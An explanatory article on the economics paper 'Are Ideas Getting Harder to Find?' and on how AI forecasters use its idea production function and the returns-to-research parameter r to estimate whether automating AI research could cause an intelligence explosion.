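# "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" and its use in forecasting AI research speedups

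## What did "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measure, and what did it find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (*American Economic Review*, 2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the rate at which various technologies improve to the amount of research devoted to improving them. In almost every case, the rate had stayed level or dropped somewhat while the amount of research had multiplied. AI forecasters, including Tom Davidson and the research group Epoch AI, later used the same framework to ask whether progress would keep accelerating if AI systems did the research on AI, or whether the rising difficulty of each new step would cancel out the extra effort.

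The article starts from a decomposition:

economic growth = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is roughly the number of researchers. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. If growth holds at 2% a year while the number of researchers rises tenfold, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

The decomposition is true by definition, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tested a further assumption, common in growth theory since Paul Romer's 1990 model, that research productivity is constant. If it is, a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth, and permanently doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

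### Counting researchers and counting ideas

Most statistics on research measure spending, so Bloom and colleagues divided R&D spending by the wage of skilled workers (the mean income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree). The result is the number of researchers that the budget could have paid for. Without this division, rising salaries would make research look less productive every year, even if ideas were no harder to find. Dividing by the wage also partly corrects for differences in talent, because if laboratories grow by hiring less able people, those people earn less and add less to the total.

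The wage index may rise too slowly, because more people now go to college and the average graduate may be less able than before. That would exaggerate the growth in research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) therefore redid the calculations in the article's *Online Appendix* with an index that grows one percentage point a year faster. This reduced the estimated fall in research productivity for the whole US economy from 5.1% a year to 4.1%.

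Ideas are harder to measure, because they have no natural unit. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines them so that each idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and a constant flow of ideas therefore produces constant exponential growth. The "number of new ideas" is then just the growth rate. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues call this a convenient definition and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" By this measure, a chip designer who adds as many transistors to a chip today as a predecessor did in 1971 contributes almost nothing, because chips already hold millions of times more transistors than they did then.

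### The evidence

For the US economy as a whole, the paper measures progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the output from given amounts of labor and capital. It derives research effort from the national accounts' figure for investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of less than two.

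An aggregate like this can mislead. Several theorists argued in the late 1990s that a growing economy keeps adding products, so the number of researchers per product might not rise, and research on each product might be as productive as ever. For this reason, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" mostly studies single technologies, matching a measure of each one's progress to the research aimed at it.

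The paper's best-known case is Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 35% a year, a rate the paper treats as constant from 1971 to 2014. Research effort, estimated from the R&D budgets of about forty chip firms and equipment makers, rose 18-fold over the same years. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues find a fall under every definition of semiconductor research they try, but its size varies. It is a factor of 8 if they weight each firm's budget by its share of semiconductor patents, and 26 with a broader definition.

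The article measures progress in crops by yield per acre. Lecture slides with the same title (Bui, 2025) tabulate the results for 1969 to 2009. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold, while research productivity fell 52-fold. Research productivity fell less for soybeans and wheat. Cotton is the exception, with research productivity rising by 1.3% a year and research effort growing only 1.7-fold when crop protection research is counted along with seed research.

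For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in years of life saved rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy rises by a roughly steady number of years per decade. Research productivity is then the years of life saved per scientific publication or per clinical trial. For heart disease, it fell 5-fold by publications and 25-fold by trials. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then declined, so its productivity per publication fell by a factor of only 1.2 over the whole period.

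Single technologies might also be unrepresentative, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines the accounts of publicly traded US firms. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample, by around 10% a year on average. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that research productivity also fell among listed Chinese firms, by 23.8% a year from 2001 to 2019, while research effort grew by 21.9% a year.

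Progress is hard to measure, but measurement error could explain the apparent fall in research productivity only if the error kept growing. According to Bui's account of the authors' reply, measured research effort doubles every ten to fifteen years or so. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would have to double that often too, and no one has seen growth like that. Understating growth by the same one percentage point every year would not explain the fall.

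### From growth rates to β

A falling ratio shows that something is getting harder but not how quickly it gets harder as technology advances. For that the authors used an equation that goes back to Jones. Romer's model implied that growth should speed up as the number of researchers rises, and in the United States it plainly had not. In 1995 Jones proposed that the existing stock of ideas can make the next one harder to find. In its general form, this idea production function is

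growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the technology level (TFP, chip density, crop yield), S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how fast progress gets harder as A rises. A positive β means ideas are getting harder to find. In Romer's case, β = 0, a given effort produces the same growth rate however high A already is. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort at one moment, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

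The ratio λ/β, or r, measures the returns to research. If research effort doubles once and stays at that level, growth in A jumps at first, then fades as A rises and further advances get harder. In the long run, A is r doublings higher than it would otherwise have been. Forecasters care about r because, in the simplest models of automated research, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

If growth is steady, two growth rates are enough to find r. When A grows at a constant rate, the left side of the equation does not change, so the right side cannot change either. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S. A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. For the product to stay constant these must be equal:

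λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

Hence

r = λ/β = growth of A / growth of S

Chip density grew 35% a year and research effort grew 6.8%. With λ = 1, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and r is about 5. Each doubling of research effort came with roughly five doublings of chip density.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1, which makes r about 0.32 (the 2017 working paper had 3.4). TFP growth slowed somewhat, so their calculation differs slightly from the one for chips. With λ = 1, research productivity equals θ · A^(−β) and falls at β times the growth rate of A. It fell by 5.1% a year while TFP grew by a little over 1.6%, a ratio of 3.1. The steady-growth formula, which ignores the slowdown, would give an r of about 0.38.

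Research productivity fell at fairly similar rates in semiconductors and the US economy as a whole, 6.8% and 5.1% a year, but β is some fifteen times larger for the economy because TFP grew much more slowly than chip density. The chip industry needs about 14% more research effort to keep density growing at the same pace after it doubles once more, while the US economy needs between eight and nine times as much effort to do the same for TFP. Semiconductors are the article's main example of declining research productivity, but their research effort had to grow so much because density grew so much, and measured by β they are among the technologies where ideas get harder to find most slowly.

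The spread across the other cases is just as wide. The table gives Bloom and colleagues' values of β calculated with the faster-growing wage index, so the figure for the economy is lower than 3.1. The values of r assume λ = 1.

| Case | Period | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Semiconductor industry TFP | 1975–2011 | 0.3 | 3 |
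| US agriculture, US R&D | 1970–2007 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −1.7 | none: ideas got easier to find |
| Listed US firms, by sales | three decades | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both semiconductor rows cover the same industry and both corn rows cover the same crop, yet r can change by half or more depending on what a researcher counts as progress or as research.

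### Objections, and what they do to β

In a short note on the working paper in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong granted that ideas are getting harder to find if one compares the level of research with percentage growth, but asked why that should be the benchmark. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses it because the models being tested make a claim about exponential growth. That is a fair reason to measure exponential growth, but it does not settle whether "harder to find" is the right description.

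Chip density rose more than three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so although the percentage gain per unit of research effort fell 18-fold, the number of transistors added per unit of effort rose well over a hundred-thousand-fold. In the economy as a whole, TFP has only about tripled since the 1930s, and even the absolute gain per unit of effort has fallen by a factor of around twelve. DeLong's point about absolute gains therefore reverses the result for chips but not for the economy. It does not change β in either case, because the exponent is the same whether the equation is written for percentage or absolute gains.

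The assumption that λ = 1 is easier to criticize, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues defend it by arguing that the wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits, that duplication should matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles in a year, and that economists do not agree on a better value. They also tried λ = 3/4. Lowering λ reduces β, proportionally when growth is steady, so β for chips would drop from about 0.19 to 0.15. But λ has little effect on r. For chips, r stays at about 5 because it depends only on the two observed growth rates. For the economy, where growth was not quite steady, r moves from 0.32 to about 0.31.

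Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first circulated in 2025. They find the same basic divergence in their own data on US private-sector employers since 1977, with growth in sales per worker about flat while R&D has tripled. But they dispute that slow growth means ideas are scarce, since regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms could also hold growth down. They therefore use patents to measure ideas, and examine the link from R&D to patents separately from the link from patents to growth.

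The link from research to patents has not weakened on most of their measures. Patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm raised its R&D by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% at the start of the period and by nearly 5% at the end. The link from patents to growth did not weaken either, and if anything grew stronger. The part of firms' growth that their patents do not explain declined from the early 1990s on. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without using patents. It finds that the effect of a firm's R&D on its own productivity rose sharply in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018.

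How much this should lower the estimate of β depends on how much each patent raises A. If each patent adds a fixed amount to A, then patents per unit of effort vary with A^(1−β), and a rising ratio implies only that β is below 1. Exponential growth could still be getting harder to sustain, and Fort and colleagues note that their result doesn't necessarily mean that an extra research dollar raises the growth rate of ideas. If each patent instead raises A by a fixed percentage, as in Bloom and colleagues' convention, then a rising ratio implies that research productivity isn't falling and that β is zero or negative. In both cases, if patents track ideas, 3.1 overstates how fast ideas get harder to find.

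That proviso matters a lot, because many inventions never become patents. Of the study's 18 tests of whether the average firm's patenting, after allowing for its research inputs, had declined over time, only two showed a clear decline, but one of them used the most conventional pairing, patent grants against R&D spending. The rising returns within firms, in both studies, are also closer in kind to λ than to β, which concerns how the whole stock of past discoveries affects the next one. The figure for the US economy therefore seems to mix the difficulty of finding ideas with other drags on growth, in unknown proportions. The figure for chip density is much less exposed to this problem, because "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured density directly rather than inferring it from economic growth.

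Fort and colleagues make another criticism that applies to every row of the table. When each case has its own β, the equation always fits, because some value of β will reconcile any two growth rates. β is a constant in Jones's equation, but in practice economists estimate a new value for each sector and period. The estimates describe what happened in each case quite well, but they give little guidance on which value to expect in a field that no one has measured.

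## How does the paper's equation become a forecast of an intelligence explosion?

In every case that Bloom and colleagues studied, people did the research. Denser chips did not produce more chip engineers, nor did higher corn yields produce more plant breeders, so research effort grew only as fast as firms and governments paid for it. AI forecasters keep the idea production function but change the source of research effort. If AI systems do all the research on AI software, better software increases research effort.

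### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose the stock of computer hardware stays fixed, and let A be software efficiency, in units such that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S is then proportional to A, and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = constant · A^λ · A^(−β) = constant · A^(λ−β)

The factor A^λ represents the growing supply of researchers, and A^(−β) represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so each advance brings the next one sooner. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. Since r = λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1, where A grows exponentially at a constant rate.

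Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress accelerates, as long as β is positive but smaller than λ. Whether falling research productivity prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how fast productivity falls as A rises.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, first 6 and then 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes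 infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but in the second the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

With λ = 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−β). The table applies this to four values of β, in this order: the estimate for the US economy, one value on each side of the threshold, and the estimate for chip density. The last column assumes the first doubling takes a month.

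| β | r | Growth rate is multiplied at each doubling by | A after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.23 | about 6 times higher |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | about 170 times higher |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.12 | infinite after about 9 months |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.74 | infinite after about 2.3 months |

The equation must stop holding at some point in the last two rows, because no real quantity can become infinite. Software on fixed hardware has some physical limit, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Whether progress accelerates before then depends on whether r starts above 1.

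### What counts as a doubling of A

Whether AI software will turn out to be more like the first row or the last depends on the units of A. For example, if economists counted every doubling of chip density as two doublings of "chip quality", β would halve and r would rise from 5 to 10 without any change in the industry.

Any unit can describe past progress, but the threshold at r = 1 holds only when A is measured in a unit where doubling A doubles research effort. Chip density and TFP do not meet this condition. The chip industry had an r of about 5 for four decades without an explosion, because doubling chip density did not double the number of chip researchers. Neither that value nor the economy's r of 0.32 can be applied directly to AI.

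For AI software, the right unit is the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of hardware can run, but better software also makes each of them more capable. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden therefore count any improvement as a doubling if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This requires estimating how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2.

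The choice has a large effect on r. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. If developers use the gains to train more capable models, the exchange rate of 2 raises r to 2.8. If the only gain that counts is the lower cost of running a model, r falls to about 1. Before any other adjustment, the same data can put r well above the threshold or close to it.

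### A one-off speedup and a sustained one

The value of r determines how the growth rate changes once AI systems do the research, but not how high it is to begin with. When a developer replaces a few thousand human researchers with a much larger number of AI systems, S jumps by some factor k, and the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of k^λ, whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, the extra speed then fades, but this can take a long time, as the second row of the table shows.

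Eth and Davidson work through a case with r = 0.7 in which software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this gain, very roughly, to the current yearly gain of the most advanced AI systems from software, hardware and spending combined. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the fifth takes less than five days.

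A forecast of very fast progress is therefore not always a forecast of an intelligence explosion. A large jump in effort can produce years of progress in months even if r is below 1. If the jump were small, an r slightly above 1 would take a long time to make much difference.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson (2023) built the first detailed forecast of this kind, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In his model, the answer depends on "effective compute", the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though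 he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

Effective compute grows through better software, more computing power per dollar, and higher spending. Davidson used the idea production function to model the first two, defining r as the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This model is equivalent to the equation above with λ = 1 and β = 1/r, because if A is proportional to cumulative effort to the power r, its growth rate is proportional to S · A^(−1/r).

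For hardware, the full *Takeoff speeds report* takes semiconductor R&D spending from Bloom and colleagues, adjusts it for inflation and extends it past 2015. It compares this spending with the growth of computing power per dollar and finds an r of 6.7 for 1970–2018 but 4.3 for 2008–2018. Davidson chose 5.2, the 2006–2022 result for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. This is close to the 5 for chip density, but the two figures use different measures of both progress and effort.

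Davidson's evidence on software was much thinner. The efficiency of image recognition had grown by about 52% a year and spending on the research by perhaps 20%, which gives an r of roughly 2.5. He then halved this to 1.25, mainly because he expected researchers to make slower progress toward general AI than on a popular benchmark where they get quick feedback. That judgment call leaves his central estimate only just above the threshold, and the simulations allow values from 0.8 to 5.

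The model also has to cover the period when AI does only some of the research. In its simplest form, research effort is human effort to the power 1−f times AI effort to the power f, where f is the share of tasks that AI performs. If human effort and hardware stay fixed, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(fλ−β), and progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1/f. This threshold is 2 when AI performs half of the tasks and falls to 1 only when AI performs all of them. Growth can still speed up before AI performs every task, because f keeps rising as the systems improve. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, uses it to determine the share of tasks that AI can automate, and updates software and hardware based on the resulting research effort.

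With Davidson's best-guess inputs and no automation, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years. Automation shortens this to about five years. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges, and the median result was about three years. The result was less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

Davidson also guessed that it would take less than a year to get from AI that matches professionals at all cognitive tasks to AI that far surpasses them. His main reason was that such AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold, at a time when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. This one-off speedup does not require r to be above 1. According to a rough calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report*, if doubling software efficiency takes four million researcher-years by then, 100 million AI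 researchers could do it in a month or less. The calculation leaves out the computing power they would need for experiments.

### Software alone

Davidson's first model let hardware and spending grow along with software. The two later Forethought reports held hardware fixed to test whether software alone could produce an explosion. Eth and Davidson estimated from past trends that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because some past progress may have depended on growing computing power. The lower range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and they concluded only that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant.

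Davidson and Houlden went on to ask how fast and how large such an explosion would be. Their model has three main inputs:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress when AI takes over all AI research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 factors of ten |

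For the initial speedup, they imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much thinking, but progress speeds up by less than that, partly because research also needs experimental compute. Their equation accounts for this by raising cognitive labor to a power α, with a median of 0.5. The faster thinking then speeds up progress by a factor of 5.5. The extra copies add a factor of only 2.8, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Together, the two factors make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers gave speedups of 10 to 28 times. The forecast uses a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

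Experimental compute also changes the threshold for acceleration. Only the cognitive labor grows with A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λα−β), and Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ, α and β. The median r of 1.2 corresponds to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by only about 3.5%. The same r raised it by 12% in the table above, where λ was 1 and there was no α.

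The third input is mostly guesswork, as the authors acknowledge. They estimate that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then add another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, such as better data and fewer biological constraints. In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it therefore drops below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings. In the median case, progress accelerates mildly and briefly, then slows over a long period.

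From these inputs, Davidson and Houlden calculate a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that they will compress more than ten. They define a year of progress as the amount that software and computing power together have recently produced in a year. They assume that software accounts for half of that, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of progress in one.

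An initial speedup of six would produce three years of progress in one without any acceleration, provided it lasted the year, and a speedup of 20 would produce ten. Davidson and Houlden spread the initial speedup evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32, which gives a 60% chance that it is above 6 and a 17% chance that it is above 20. Their simulations give a 57% chance of three years in one and an 18% chance of ten. The feedback loop barely changes these two headline numbers because it speeds up some runs, while others slow down where r is too low or the limits are too close. The forecast of three years in one therefore depends mainly on the size of the initial speedup, and also on r not being so low that the extra speed quickly disappears.

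The ten-year figure is less stable. In a variant where AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of three years of progress in one year is almost unchanged, at 59%, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. That variant starts with a higher r and more room for improvement, because the simulation begins before AI has made the easier discoveries. The authors call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

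### Technology in general

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the equation to technology in general and argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. This does not require r to be above 1, because the research effort can come from growth in AI rather than from growth in the technology that the AI is improving. A century of TFP growth in a decade means growth of about 16% a year instead of 1.6%. Under the equation, with the economy's β of 3.1 and λ = 1, research effort would have to jump tenfold at the start and then grow by about 50% a year. It has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s.

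*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a model with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, so no single sector has to pass the threshold by itself.

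Automating hardware research lowers the r that software needs for progress to accelerate. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency times computing power per dollar, with λ = 1 and spending fixed. If AI does all the research in both sectors, 1% more research effort eventually raises software efficiency by r_S% and computing power per dollar by r_H%, where r_S and r_H are the values of r for software and hardware. Research effort then rises by (r_S + r_H)%, and progress accelerates if r_S + r_H is above 1. If AI does only a share f of hardware research and human effort there stays constant, hardware contributes f × r_H to the sum instead of r_H. With Davidson's value of 5.2 for r_H, automating 5% of chip research contributes 0.26, which lowers the r_S needed from 1 to about 0.74. This simple version assumes that factories can produce better chips as soon as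 researchers have designed them.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, meaning that growth becomes infinite in the equations. Tasks that AI cannot yet perform do not prevent this in their model, as long as AI takes them over quickly enough.

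## How large are the returns to research in AI software?

Estimating r from history requires data on software efficiency and research effort for the same field and years. If both grew steadily, r is the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. In computer vision, for example, the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. The number of researchers publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of about 1.45.

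### Chess engines, solvers and image recognition

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made the first systematic attempt to estimate r for software. They began by rerunning the calculation for the whole US economy on Bloom and colleagues' data, and got about 0.25 instead of 0.32. They also found that research effort and TFP had risen so closely together that 67 years of data contain about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would. They could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on TFP. Accepting the figure of 0.25 therefore requires other grounds for believing that research drives productivity.

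Erdil and colleagues' best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Developers test proposed changes to it on a shared platform, and they used the number of tests per day to measure research effort. To measure efficiency, they converted gains in the engine's chess rating into computation saved, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests per day by 23%, so the simple ratio of the growth rates is 2.4. But when they fitted the full equation to 255 data points, they estimated r at only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

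The two results differ so much because the simple ratio assumes that growth has reached a steady rate. The full equation allows for growth that is still slowing down and for sudden jumps, like the one in 2020 when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. If r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Much of the observed 55% would then be temporary or due to rare jumps.

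For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate of efficiency, which they compared to the number of people publishing in the field. A single growth rate cannot determine λ and β, so they started from a very vague prior, which put r between about 0.03 and 37 with 90% probability, and updated it on that rate.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
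|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (training) | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, excludes values below 1. That estimate also has the weakest basis, because its two-year doubling time combines the usual doubling time for Moore's law with a remark in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The medians for the two AI fields are close to the simple ratio. For Stockfish, that ratio was nearly three times too high, judged by the fuller method. With only one growth rate for each AI field, no one can check whether the ratio is also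 too high there.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the paper, gives Stockfish the most weight because it has the best data, and treats the result as weak evidence against runaway progress. But Stockfish is a chess engine, which is a narrow program, and its figure measures the return to running more tests, which is not quite the same as the return to adding researchers.

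### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson instead put the most weight on computer vision, as the field closest to frontier AI. They started from Epoch AI's median of 1.4 and noted that a preliminary analysis of language models had given a value at least as high.

They made two upward adjustments. They thought r could be up to twice as high because different kinds of software gain can stack. They also allowed another factor of about 2 because efficiency data leave out new capabilities. For example, a model that can hold a useful conversation is worth more than one that only completes text, even if both need the same computation. These adjustments gave the range of 1 to 4, so they judged that r has probably been above 1.

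They then halved the range, to between 0.5 and 2, because growth in hardware had also contributed to past progress. It let researchers run more experiments, and it may also have kept easy discoveries available, because each new scale of computation made new kinds of algorithm worth trying. The lower values apply if progress needs large experiments, and the higher ones if methods that need little computation, such as better prompting, can achieve a lot.

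All these factors are rough judgments, and the downward adjustment cancels one of the upward ones. The midpoint of the final range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 1. The historical data support an r above 1 only if they still apply once the amount of hardware stops growing.

### Language models, measured by papers and by laboratory inputs

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same Bayesian method to language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. They also made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

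*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) bases a forecast on these results. Averaging across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half of full automation, provided that r stays the same and no other bottleneck appears.

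The year-and-a-half figure depends on λ − β, but the data constrain λ and β individually much less than they constrain their ratio. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, the calculation gives about 3.7 years.

Papers are also a poor measure of what happens inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from the inputs of one laboratory, OpenAI, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They assumed steady growth and treated research effort as a combination of staff and compute:

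r = growth of A / (ε × growth of compute + (1 − ε) × growth of staff)

Here ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. In a competitive market it should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Another calculation, which includes equity but counts only research staff, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 0.67.

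Training efficiency grew by a factor of about 3 a year, staff by 2.3, and compute spending by 3.7. As continuously compounded annual growth rates, these are 1.1, 0.85, and 1.3.

If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. But compute grew faster than staff, so counting both inputs raises the growth rate of effort to 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and lowers r to 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

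The value of 0.96 applies to a laboratory whose compute is growing, but if hardware is fixed, only labor can increase. Ho and Whitfill's baseline is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which effort equals compute to the power ε times labor to the power 1 − ε. A 1% increase in labor alone then raises effort by only about a third of 1%, so the value of r that determines whether progress accelerates is a third of 0.96, or 0.32. The same adjustment reduces the estimates from paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.63, all below the threshold for acceleration.

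Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a similar cut, since their α is the same quantity as 1 − ε. Their median case uses 0.5 for α and 2.4 for λ/β, while the laboratory calculation uses 0.33 and 0.96. The difference in λ/β is larger, so most of the disagreement is about how productive research has been, including how much to credit new capabilities, rather than about compute.

The size of the cut is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025) found in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that labor can easily replace research compute under one specification and hardly at all under another.

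### Errors in measuring effort and efficiency

Paper counts miss work that spills over from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research. Leaving out a field biases r only if effort there grew at a different rate. The laboratory calculation leaves out academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill add that outside ideas may matter less than they appear, because academics can rarely test them at the scale of frontier models.

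Paper counts can also err in the other direction. They leave out company researchers who train models without publishing, and if that group grew faster than the number of papers, the estimate of r is too high. The two estimates for language models suggest how large this error could be. Both assume that software improves about threefold a year. The estimate based on papers puts r at 1.9, which implies that research effort grew by very roughly 80% a year. The other measures effort by the combined staff and compute at OpenAI, which grew about threefold a year.

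Neither measure includes spending on data. AI companies now pay billions of dollars for training data and for the simulated environments in which models practice tasks. If this spending has grown faster than the inputs that researchers count, the estimate of r is again too high.

Nearly all the estimates for AI measure output by training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run depends on inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues say no one knows how similar r is under the two measures, so the direction of the resulting bias is unknown.

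Leaving out improvements made after a model's main training run biases estimates of r downward. A single such improvement has typically raised performance by as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, the gain from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to roughly 10 times more training compute.

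Gains in capability are harder to account for. Many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. If so, gains in capability add more to research than the same gains in headcount, and the estimate of r is too low. But if A measured intelligence directly, it would probably have grown much more slowly than training efficiency has, and the estimate of r would be lower.

### How fast is AI software improving?

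The growth rate of A is as uncertain as the growth of effort. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) both estimate that it falls by a factor of about 3 a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) found a factor of 6 with their main method and 20 with another, and Scher (2025) found a median of 16. The post's own best guess, which includes improvements after the main training run, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

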